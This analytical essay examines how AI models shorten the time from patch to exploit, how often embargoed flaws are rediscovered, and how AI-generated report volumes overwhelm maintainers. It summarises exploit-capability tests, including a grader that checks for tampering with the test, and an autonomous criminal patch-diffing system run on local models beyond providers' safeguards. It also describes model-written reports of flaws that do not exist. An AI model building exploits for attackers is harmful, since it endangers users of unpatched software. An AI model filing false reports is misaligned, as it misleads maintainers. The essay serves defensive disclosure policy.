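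Here the model received what an attacker could get on the day of the patch: the old and new compiled files, Microsoft's public table of function names, its short advisory, and the output of standard tools that reconstruct readable code and list the functions that changed. It could test its code on a virtual machine running the vulnerable version of Windows. To grade the result, the researchers recompiled the model's code and ran it from an ordinary account on a fresh machine. They checked whether Windows crashed and, for an exploit, whether the account had gained full control. They then used a second model to look for cheating, such as tampering with the check.

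Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws, the first in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200 in usage fees. It built full exploits for eight flaws for $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* reports that all eight were ready within 18 hours. The lack of source code therefore slowed the model but did not stop it. Xiao and colleagues note that the model worked faster than a typical managed fleet of Windows machines receives its updates.

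Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced a PoC for 13 of those. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the ratings, which Microsoft calibrated to human researchers, may have to change. The model also built a full exploit for a flaw in the "unlikely" group, which is stronger evidence because a PoC alone doesn't contradict a rating about exploitation.

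### What the weaker models could do

| Result | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox PoCs, out of 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox exploits, out of 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Windows PoCs, out of 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Windows exploits, out of 21 | 8 | 0 |

Opus 4.8, the best public model in the study, was not far behind Mythos Preview at finding and triggering flaws. Its first Firefox PoC took eight minutes, less than Mythos Preview needed, according to SecurityWeek. The older Opus 4.5 produced two Firefox PoCs. On Windows, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each reached 13 flaws.

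By mid-2026, several models could work out what a fix had repaired, but only one could regularly use that knowledge to take control of a machine. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each built one Firefox exploit. No public model built one for Windows, although Opus 4.8 assembled several of the necessary pieces.

Mythos Preview was also more reliable. When Xiao and colleagues gave the three best models 50 attempts at each Firefox PoC, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on one. An attacker can rerun a less reliable model, so reliability affects the cost of an attack more than whether it is possible.

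### How far the results carry

The Firefox exploits took over a standalone copy of the JavaScript engine. Attacks on a browser usually begin in the engine, and the attacker needs further steps to reach the rest of the computer. The Windows flaws all belong to one class, which the researchers chose because a program can check whether the attack worked. An attacker can use them only after getting onto the machine in some other way. The results therefore don't show how quickly a model could exploit the flaws a hospital fears most, which let an outsider in over the network.

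The researchers also helped the model by supplying a working copy of the vulnerable software and setting up Windows to crash as soon as the model triggered a memory error, which gave it clear feedback. They acknowledge that real attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

Their data don't fully support their conclusion that one person can turn a month of patches into exploits "in a single afternoon", with no special expertise and for a few thousand dollars. In their tests, Mythos Preview built exploits for 16 of 39 flaws, the slowest Windows exploit took about 18 hours, and the Windows exploits alone cost $15,700. No novice took part, and specialists had designed the set-up. However, each attempt had a fixed budget, and a determined attacker could spend more on the 23 flaws the model failed to exploit.

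Tests built by other researchers provide a partial check. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two. One is ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, which covers 41 patched flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The model receives the vulnerable engine and the fix. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine process for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so for any flaw with the standard tools, though one managed two with its developer's own software around it. Anthropic ran its own models here too, but Lee and Brumley verified the results and transcripts.

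The V8 flaws come from a public tracker of exploits, so a model might have seen some solutions in training. Lee describes one case that memorization can't easily explain. For a 2023 flaw, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee and the writer of a published exploit had once discussed privately and dismissed as too complex.

ExploitGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions, is broader and gives a lower success rate. It contains 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. The model gets a description of the flaw and a PoC instead of the fix, so the test covers only the step from PoC to exploit. With a two-hour limit and some common defences turned off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws (17%) and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview broke into the target through a different flaw than the one it was given.

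Progress up to that point had been fast. In *CVE-Bench* (2025), a web application test from March, teams of AI agents exploited at most 13% of known flaws in five attempts. That October, *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) reported reasonable success on simple flaws in libraries but consistent failure on services with several components. Agents often ran the attack code without triggering the flaw because they had not set up the software correctly or could not log in. Anthropic's study removed this obstacle by providing a prepared target, but setup and login may slow real attackers more than reading the fix does. Even so, Cheng and colleagues expected in May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months, so the June results probably understate what attackers will be able to do at the end of the year.

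### First-hand accounts from React and cohttp

The best-known account from outside a laboratory comes from Himanshu Anand, the analyst who listed the assumptions behind the 90-day wait. The Decoder reports that Anand used a language model to turn the source code of several security fixes for React, a widely used framework for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. He tried it only on his own machine, against a test application, and it only stopped the application from responding. By the standards of Anthropic's study, that is closer to a PoC than to an exploit that takes control. The time he took is also within the range that Mythos Preview needed for most of its Firefox PoCs, so the two accounts agree well.

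React's public post about the flaws helped Anand, who has worked in security for more than a decade. His experiment shows how much time a model can save an expert on an easy flaw, but not that a beginner could have done the same.

Real attackers quickly targeted an earlier React flaw, "React2Shell", which let outsiders run commands on a server. Lachlan Davidson reported it on 29 November 2025, and the fix came out on 3 December. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes scanning and attempted attacks within hours, which Cloudflare can see directly because it carries traffic for many websites. But according to Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, a genuine proof-of-concept exploit took about 30 hours to circulate publicly. Attackers on the first day must have built their own exploits or sent code that didn't work, and a count of attempts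 includes both. It is also not known how many of them used AI.

Publishing a fix can also start a search for unreported flaws in the code around it. On 11 December, React (2025) announced two more flaws, which researchers had found while trying to get past the first patch. Neither let an attacker run commands, but everyone who had updated promptly had to update again.

The interval was much shorter for cohttp, a library for building web servers in the OCaml programming language. Probes reportedly reached a maintainer's server about ten minutes after the fix went public in 2026. OCaml's official record of the flaw, *OSEC-2026-16* (2026), lists all versions before 6.3.0 as affected. The flaw let an outsider request files outside the folder the server was meant to share. A single well-chosen request is enough to exploit such a mistake, so an attack doesn't require hours of work.

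The probes may have had nothing to do with this fix, although ten minutes would be plausible for an automated system that watches for fixes. Bassill's *Path-based attacks against web servers* describes a series of requests of the same general type in the logs of an ordinary web server, and calls such attacks old and "still everywhere". A scanner that tries them on every machine it finds would eventually reach the maintainer's server too. Linking the probes to the fix would require knowing how often similar requests had arrived in the weeks before, or finding something in the probes that was specific to cohttp. *Cohttp*, a late-August entry in the vulnerability tracker vuln.today, lists no public exploit and no confirmed attacks. The case is weak evidence that the fix prompted the probes, though it is still a warning that this could happen.

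### Attackers who have automated the work

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November 2026, gives stronger evidence. It describes a fully autonomous system used to attack real targets, which GTIG found on a server that the operators had left exposed. Two months earlier, GTIG had not seen such a system in use, according to Riley (2026) in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. The system, called exploit_agent, connects several AI agents to commercial models and to models running on the operators' own machines. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it.

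This is the sequence that Anthropic tested, carried through to an actual attack. The operators also avoided a difficulty in the Firefox calculation by waiting for patch announcements, in which the vendors identified the changes that mattered. Because the operators used locally hosted models, a commercial provider's safeguards could not have blocked all of the work, although the published accounts do not show which model wrote which exploit.

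The server held data stolen from victims. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the victims included French media, entertainment and education websites. The operators' comments were in Russian, but GTIG did not name a group or a state. It is unclear how much of the stolen data came from exploits the system derived from patches. The same server also held scripts for guessing passwords, and Markovic quotes a comment that describes the project as a "pilot". GTIG has shown that attackers have built the whole chain and used it, but no one has published how long it takes or how often it works.

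In late August, attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, and used them before a patch existed. Riley reports that the security company Huntress and other researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after disclosure, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, tracked a mass campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. Riley says the attackers probably used language models to build their exploits, but this is unconfirmed. Because other attackers already had an exploit, the four days don't measure how long it takes to build one from a fix alone.

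On October 21, developers patched two flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and within days people had posted hundreds of supposed exploits. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them, according to Otto. Exploits that don't work still take up defenders' time, because someone has to test each one. They also distort any statistic that treats the appearance of exploit code as the start of the danger, as the Zero Day Clock did in its first version.

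GTIG expects attackers to keep choosing patched flaws because, as Riley explains, a model has a limited amount of material to study for a patched flaw, whereas a search for a new one has no obvious end. GTIG found that these systems currently sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to detect, but it expects this to change as the tools improve.

### Is zero a good estimate?

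Under its new policy, Project Zero no longer withholds technical details for 30 days after a fix, mainly because it assumes that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch is released. Silvanovich calls this a "reasonable, though imperfect" model of how attackers behave. She argues that if attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, withholding the details protects no one and may give users false comfort.

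| Case | Clock starts | Interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| cohttp | Fix public | About 10 minutes | Probes, possibly unrelated |
| Anand's React test | Start of work on the fix | 30 minutes | Code that stops a test application |
| Firefox, from Xiao and colleagues | Start of work on the fix | Just under 1 hour | First of 8 exploits for 18 flaws |
| React2Shell, from Cloudflare | Disclosure | Hours | Attempted attacks |
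| React2Shell, from Davidson | Disclosure | About 30 hours | First genuine public PoC |
| PaperCut, from Riley | Disclosure | 4 days | Mass campaign |

A delay of zero is most accurate for the time it takes to learn what a fix repaired. In Anthropic's two tests, Mythos Preview reached 32 of 39 flaws, most of the Firefox ones in well under an hour, and weaker public models were close behind. Zero is less accurate for exploits, because the successful ones took between one and 18 hours and 23 of the 39 flaws had none within the budget. For actual attacks, zero is wrong in the great majority of cases, since attackers never use most flaws. GTIG reports that attackers exploited 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so the delay for a typical fix is indefinite.

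That last objection matters less than it seems to, because defenders have to decide how quickly to install urgent fixes before they know which flaws attackers will choose. Assuming they have zero days is safer than assuming too many. If an attack actually comes after three days, a defender who planned for 30 may lose the server, while one who planned for zero loses little by having patched early.

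Silvanovich, though, uses it to decide whether researchers should withhold details, and here the PHP case counts against her. If most of the exploits posted in the first days failed, many would-be attackers had read the fix, asked a model for an exploit and still not got one that worked. A full technical account from the finder could then have supplied what they were missing. Withholding details after a fix therefore still hinders less capable attackers, and its value depends on how many of them there are and how quickly their tools improve. It is worth very little against a group with a model like Mythos Preview.

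For open-source software, the delay can even be negative. In the Firefox example, it is almost minus 18 days when measured from the release of the fixed version, because the attacker could have begun when the change entered the repository. Withholding an advisory doesn't help. Maintainers can shorten the exposure by releasing a fix soon after they make the code public, and Mozilla has moved in that direction by issuing Firefox's smaller updates about once a week instead of once a month.

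## How likely a secret flaw is to be found again during the embargo

An embargo protects users only while no hostile party knows of the flaw. In the image-library example, the maintainer took 50 days to release a fix. If a criminal group found the flaw on day ten, the hospital was open to attack for the next 40 days, and nobody warned it to switch off the image decoder. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how often a second party finds the same flaw and what that party does with it.

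The 90-day custom relies on rediscovery being rare. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the US standards agency NIST and two universities, cites an estimated rediscovery rate of about 5.7% a year. That estimate dates from 2017, and other researchers disputed it the same year.

### Two measurements from before AI

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits that a private group had developed between 2002 and 2016 for flaws it kept secret. They divided the period into intervals and calculated the share of the stockpile that outsiders had found and made public by the end of each one, removing those flaws before the next count. The median share was 5.76% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over the whole 14 years, outsiders made about 40% of the flaws public.

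The 90-day figure is probably too low. A steady rate of 5.76% a year would produce about 1.4% in 90 days, but short intervals often contain no collisions, which lowers the median; for 30-day intervals, the median was zero.

The same data can support a higher yearly rate. In a separate analysis of 127 of the exploits, Ablon and Bogart estimated an average life of 6.9 years before an outsider made the flaw public. At a constant rate, that means outsiders find about 13.5% of the flaws each year. This analysis left out flaws that disappeared when developers rewrote the code and flaws whose status was uncertain, which explains part of the difference.

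Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied flaws reported to vendors. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when two separate parties reported it, and in practice both reports had to come before the fix became public. Almost all the flaws were of high or critical severity.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
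| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are corrected figures. The first version of the study included repeat reports from the same person and duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had created. Removing them lowered the rates for both browsers by about three percentage points.

Herr and colleagues rejected RAND's yearly rate, and especially its 90-day rate of under 1%. Their own three-month rates were 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android. Ablon and Bogart had suggested that private exploit developers look for different flaws than public bug hunters do and use different techniques. Both results could be right, because RAND measured how often the public found a private group's flaws, while Herr and colleagues measured how often any two reporters, including the vendor's own testers, found the same flaw.

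The safety of an embargo depends on the chance that an attacker finds a flaw that a researcher has reported. RAND measured the reverse, and its figure can't simply be converted. Suppose attackers hold 100 flaws, researchers report 2,000, and six are on both lists. The researchers have found 6% of the attackers' flaws, but the attackers have found only 0.3% of the researchers' flaws. But both studies undercount rediscovery because they miss anyone who finds a flaw and says nothing, as an attacker would. Even rediscoveries by researchers can go unrecorded. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

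### From a yearly rate to the risk during an embargo

If the chance of rediscovery is the same every day, the probability that someone finds the flaw again during an embargo is

P = 1 − exp(−rate × days)

The term exp(−rate × days) is the chance that nobody else finds the flaw in that number of days. If 5.7% of flaws are found again within a year, the daily rate is −ln(1 − 0.057) / 365, or about 0.00016. At that rate, the chance that a flaw is found again within 90 days is 1.4%. The last row of the table assumes a much higher rate, which no study has measured.

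| Assumed rediscovery | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 20% a year | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 50% in 90 days | 21% | 37% | 50% |

At the two lower rates, a flaw is about a third as likely to be found again during a 30-day embargo as during a 90-day one. At the highest rate, it is more than two fifths as likely, because many of the rediscoveries happen early.

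Rediscoveries may come even earlier than the formula predicts. Herr and colleagues found that 6.9% of the Chrome flaws had a second report after one month and 9.5% after three. At the formula's constant rate, the one-month figure would have been only 3.3%. For Android it was 13.9%, against 7.2% from the formula. The later slowdown is partly an artefact, since people have little reason to report a flaw once the vendor has fixed it. But some flaws are also much easier to find than others, and a second searcher is likely to find those first.

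The formula also assumes that no attacker knew of the flaw at the start. The start should be the day of discovery, not the day of the report, because a finder with a backlog may report a flaw long after finding it. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a June 2026 review of Anthropic's public record of its findings, counted 23,019 candidate flaws, of which Anthropic had sent 1,596 to maintainers. Garrity calculated that working through the list at the pace of those reports would take about 2.4 years. Many candidates may not be real flaws, but a real one that waited that long would have about a 13% chance of rediscovery at RAND's rate and about a 41% chance at 20% a year.

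### What finders and maintainers report now

No one appears to have published a measured rediscovery rate for the period since AI models began finding flaws in large numbers. Anthropic says it is seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve, and Silvanovich considers rediscovery more likely than before. Neither gives a number, although Anthropic and Silvanovich's organisation both report enough flaws to count how often the vendor already knew.

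Garrity found several entries in Anthropic's ledger in which a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report to the maintainer. Similarly, the security company AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. These cases show that different searchers find the same flaws, but not how often this happens during an embargo, because any embargo would have ended once the fix was out.

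Maintainers have better evidence on timing. Lang (2026) wrote on 29 April in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a thread on an open-source security mailing list, that Red Hat's cryptography team was receiving duplicate reports during the embargo period from independent groups using language models. Three weeks later, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported more than once. This is the closest thing to a published rate, but it is one developer's impression of one project, and it can't go into the formula without a time period.

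The Linux kernel's security list had the same problem. Linus Torvalds, the kernel's founder, blamed "enormous duplication" on people running the same tools, according to Slashdot. According to new kernel documentation, several researchers find the same bug this way, often on the same day. Torvalds concluded that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", Tom's Hardware reports. However, some of the duplicate reports were for flaws that developers had fixed a week or a month earlier, so they don't count as rediscoveries of a secret flaw.

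One contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) had seen little evidence of duplicates. The contributor had sent about a dozen reports to one major project and hadn't heard that any was a repeat. If a third of that project's flaws had been reported twice, about a quarter of all reports would be repeats, and the chance of sending twelve reports with no repeats would be 3%. Duplicates were probably rarer there than at Samba, unless the project was slow to reply.

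### Why two searches find the same flaw, or miss it

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily cheap models can repeat a discovery. The researchers, who work for AISLE, chose 95 flaws that the company's AI system had found in eight open-source projects. Ten small models each made four passes over the old code. The best model found 65 of the flaws, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, found 62. Together, the ten models found 85.

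The test was easier than a real search because it pointed each model to between one and seven files, including the flawed one. Someone searching a whole project would probably find fewer flaws. When the models had a short briefing on the code, there were 21 flaws that all ten found and 11 that none found. Of the 21, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, which many web applications use. Nine of the 11 were in C, which developers use for infrastructure such as OpenSSL.

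Rediscovery looks much less certain when models have to search compiled programs without hints. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models twelve Windows components without source code. Across all their experiments, the models found 146 previously unknown flaws. The best model found 116 distinct flaws in the main comparison, while the three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each. In 77 of 110 cases where a model found an unknown flaw, another model had already inspected the same function but never reported a flaw there.

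Chance also matters because a model doesn't find the same things every time. In *HoF-Bench*, one pass found on average 68% of what four passes found. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran each model twice, and between 35% and 83% of the confirmed flaws from either run appeared in both. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical runs produced 243 findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

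*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with ordinary software bugs, many of them unrelated to security. Only 57% to 63% of the findings from one run turned up in another run of the same model. But when all nine runs of one model found a bug, other models found it 87% of the time, compared with 5% for bugs that all nine runs missed. If the same is true of security flaws, a finder could rerun its own search to estimate which of its undisclosed flaws others are likely to know about.

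Paina and colleagues also found that the bugs from repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other more than with the bugs maintainers fixed, by a median factor of 6.3 within each type of bug. Rediscovery rates from the years when people did most of the searching may therefore be too low for flaws that AI finds. The smaller overlap with maintainers' fixes also means that ordinary maintenance won't remove many of these bugs before another model finds them.

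If a model finds a flaw only occasionally, the chance that it will be found again depends mostly on the number of searches. If each search has an independent 1% chance of finding the flaw, ten searches have about a 10% chance and 100 searches have about a 63% chance. As more people get access to capable models, they will run more searches. Lbath and colleagues conclude that open-weight models became about as autonomous as earlier closed models within months, at both finding and confirming flaws.

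But a large remaining stock of flaws makes it less likely that a particular one will be found again. If a program has 1,000 equally findable flaws and an attacker finds 100, the chance that a particular embargoed flaw is among them is 10%. With 10,000 flaws, it is 1%. Fixing flaws shrinks the stock, but the easy ones tend to be fixed first, and developers keep adding new code. It is unclear whether searching will eventually exhaust the supply. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear depletion in mature software and another that observed a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits.

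Severity may also affect rediscovery, though Silvanovich argues that it doesn't change how likely attackers are to discover a flaw. Bugcrowd, a bug-bounty company, gave Herr and colleagues figures showing that rediscovery was least common for the most severe flaws, at 16.9%, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two categories. But these figures cover friendly finders looking for rewards, and attackers may concentrate on the flaws most useful to them.

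### Friendly and hostile finders

Nearly all the recent evidence concerns well-intentioned finders, because a duplicate becomes known only when someone reports it. A second report takes up the maintainer's time but doesn't directly endanger users, and it can help the maintainer decide which flaws to fix first. The danger is that the second finder publishes early or the news leaks.

The duplicate reports still help estimate how often attackers find the same flaws, since attackers can use the same tools. If friendly researchers report one in three flaws again during the embargo, and attackers search the same code one tenth as much, the formula gives about a 4% chance that an attacker finds a given flaw. If attackers search as much as friendly researchers do, the chance is one in three. Nobody knows the real ratio, and attackers may prefer software that friendly researchers neglect.

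At least one criminal group has probably used AI to find an unpatched flaw. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* describes a case that Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) made public in May 2026. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool through a logic error, a kind of flaw that traditional scanners tend to miss. GTIG had high confidence that the group had used a model both to find the flaw and to build the exploit. The code contained an invented severity score and textbook-style explanations, which are typical of model output. Google worked with the vendor on a patch before the group could carry out a planned mass attack. Nothing in the article suggests that the flaw was under embargo at the time, so the case doesn't show that attackers are using AI to rediscover flaws already reported in private.

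If attackers were often finding embargoed flaws and using them widely, zero-day attacks should have risen sharply. GTIG's monthly count rose in 2026, but far less than the number of disclosures. The small share of AI-found flaws that VulnCheck saw under attack also suggests a low rate of rediscovery, especially as some of those attacks may have begun after disclosure. But an attacker who uses a secret flaw against only a few victims won't appear in these counts until someone traces a break-in to that flaw.

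## How long vendors and maintainers take to fix what AI finds

The longer a reported flaw stays unfixed, the more likely it is that someone else will find it. In the image-library example, the maintainer needed 50 days to release one fix. If twenty other reports had arrived in the same week, the maintainer, working at the same speed, would have taken far longer to fix most of them. AI models now produce reports in batches of that size.

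### Why the wait grows

Handling a vulnerability report takes more than writing a patch. Daniel Stenberg founded and still leads curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) lists what each report requires: verifying the claim, judging its importance, writing a patch, working out when the flaw entered the code, writing an advisory, and discussing all this with the reporter and the rest of the team. If the team doesn't keep up with incoming reports, he writes, "the backlog just grows".

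Suppose the image library's maintainer can finish two reports a week but receives three. The backlog grows by one report a week. After 26 weeks it contains 26 reports, which will take 13 weeks to clear, so a new report that waits its turn will just miss a 90-day deadline. After a year, the wait is 26 weeks, even though each fix still takes the maintainer half a week.

Waits can become long even when the maintainer has enough capacity on average, because reports arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, in which both the gaps between reports and the repair times vary at random, the average time from report to fix is

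T = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of reports the maintainer can finish in a week and λ is the number that arrive. If the maintainer can finish two a week, the average is one week when one report arrives per week, five weeks when 1.8 arrive, and ten weeks when 1.9 arrive. Real arrivals can be even burstier than the model assumes. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, reports that curl once received 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier.

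A maintainer can fix the most urgent flaws first, but the others then wait longer, and someone still has to assess each report to find out whether it is urgent. A disclosure deadline can push a vendor that has been ignoring reports to act, but it doesn't give an overworked maintainer more time.

### Anthropic's dashboard, stage by stage

Anthropic publishes running totals for the flaws its models find in open-source software. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November 2026:

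| Stage | Meaning | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Distinct crashes or suspected flaws that a model produced, before any check | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | An outside security firm examined the finding | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | The firm judged the flaw to be real | 6,009 |
| Reported | Anthropic or a firm sent the maintainer a report | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | The maintainer responded | 3,635 |
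| Patched | The project fixed the flaw after the report | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed 1,862 of the reported findings. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers without that check, and warns that they may contain false positives. Up to 4,147 confirmed findings had therefore not gone to a maintainer. Some were duplicates of known flaws, but Anthropic says many real ones are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. About 28,000 other candidates had gone to neither a reviewer nor a maintainer.

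The totals for 22 May show how fast each stage has grown. The counts of reports and patches come from Coopersmith's mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and the counts for earlier stages come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026).

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
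| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

Over 164 days, the share of reported flaws with a patch rose from about 6% to 12%, but the number without a patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At three patches a day, maintainers would need about four years to patch them all, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

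The 12% looks worse than it is because many of the November reports were recent. Anthropic made a similar point in May, when most reports were still early in their 90-day window. By November, though, all 1,596 reports in the May total were at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws in that group, only 39% of the group would have been fixed. If a quarter of the group later proved to be duplicates or mistakes, the figure would be 53%. By comparison, vendors fixed about 85% of the flaws in Project Zero's long-run count within 90 days.

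The four-year estimate treats all the reports as one queue, but they are spread across 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each. Some maintainers may have fixed everything they received, while others may not have opened their first report.

### How far to trust the totals

Patch counts can miss some fixes. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic uses Claude to search for those fixes, according to its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). In September, Garrity (2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's itemised ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The dashboard reported 421 patched findings, but the ledger showed only 202, across 113 projects. Anthropic had also updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so the publication dates on its entries do not show when Anthropic revealed each finding.

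Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. These shouldn't count as patches under the definition in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), which requires a patch to have "landed" after the report. On the dashboard itself, however, "patched" means that the maintainer has created and released a fix. The difference between landing and release can matter, since Firefox users waited a median of 19 days between a public code change and the release containing it.

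The count also became broader, since the May figures covered only Mythos Preview and the November figures include other Claude models. In May, Anthropic said it sent direct reports at maintainers' request, but by November it was also sending some without a request. However, Anthropic found that many reported findings duplicated others it had made, and removing them in November lowered the total below October's. The increase of 21 reports a day therefore understates how many reports maintainers received, and someone has to read a duplicate before dismissing it.

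It is hard to know how many of the direct reports are wrong. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may decline to fix. Garrity contrasts it with curl, whose maintainers accepted only one of five Mythos Preview findings as a vulnerability. Five findings are far too few to estimate a general rate, but they can serve as a pessimistic case. If only a fifth of the 3,225 direct reports were valid, maintainers would have had about 2,500 real flaws to fix, and the 629 patches would cover a quarter of them.

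Severity ratings give maintainers limited help in choosing what to fix first. Garrity found that, among findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. The outside firms gave the same rating as Claude in 88% of cases, so their review did little to close this gap. Maintainers know which parts of their code an attacker can reach, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude lacks some of their project-specific rules.

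Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about a programme that found so many flaws when almost none had been patched. He also objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Until the disclosure window closes, the ledger shows a reported finding's status, discovery date and severity ratings, but not the project or the type of flaw. Outsiders can't assess the flaw until Anthropic publishes the details, which they can then check against a digital fingerprint in the ledger. The discrepancies Garrity identified justify some of this suspicion, but they don't explain the gap between reports and patches, which is large even under generous assumptions.

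### Fast fixes and unfinished ones

Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the estimated 530 such flaws it had reported, so the average leaves out the slower fixes still in progress. It shows that maintainers can fix a serious flaw quickly once they get to it, but not how long a new report will wait.

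Dark Reading's *Open Source Flaws Take Years to Find* describes similar results from an older GitHub study of more than 45,000 active repositories, in which flaws took about a month to fix once discovered. Urgent flaws can be fixed much faster. The React team released a fix for React2Shell four days after receiving the report in 2025. A typical fix time of two to four weeks would fit easily within a 90-day disclosure deadline, as long as the maintainer can start promptly.

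Large companies have increased the number of flaws they fix more than volunteer projects have. Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counts 570 fixed flaws in July, 400 in August and 974 in September. *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) gives the total for October. In the spring, a monthly total of 167 was close to a record. Microsoft (2026) said in May that its own staff had found a larger share of the flaws than before, many with a new AI scanning system, and that it validated every flaw the same way as an outside report.

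These figures measure how many flaws Microsoft fixes, but not how long each fix took. When a company's own staff find a flaw, outsiders usually can't tell when they found it, and no outside finder is threatening to publish it. A record month could mean faster repairs, the release of fixes for a larger backlog, or both. After the September release, CyberScoop (2026) reported no matching surge in exploited zero-days, so any longer waits had not yet led to a visible rise in attacks.

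Anthropic reports that customers used its Opus 4.7 model to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after it released Claude Security, a tool that scans companies' code and proposes fixes. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day for the open-source flaws on the dashboard. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and private coordination. The two counts aren't equivalent, because Anthropic doesn't break down the companies' flaws by severity or say whether the fixes had reached users. Mozilla, which also controls its own code, found and fixed 271 flaws for a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

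Open-source maintainers have fewer ways to expand their capacity. Some have asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they need time to design patches, and Anthropic's new policy provides for agreeing on a pace with projects that face many findings. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in some of its targets, which adds to the load. *Security Stagflation*, an essay by Atkinson from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, reports that the bug-bounty company HackerOne paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty as discoveries outpaced maintainers' ability to fix them.

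### What reports cost curl

For much of 2025, curl received many security reports that described no flaw at all. According to LWN, Stenberg estimated that one in six reports used to be genuine, but that the rate had dropped to one in 20 or 30. The rest included "AI slop", confident model-written reports about functions that didn't exist or crashes that never happened. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of submissions were slop and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities, with roughly two reports arriving a week. At that rate, the team had to assess around ten weeks of reports to find one real vulnerability.

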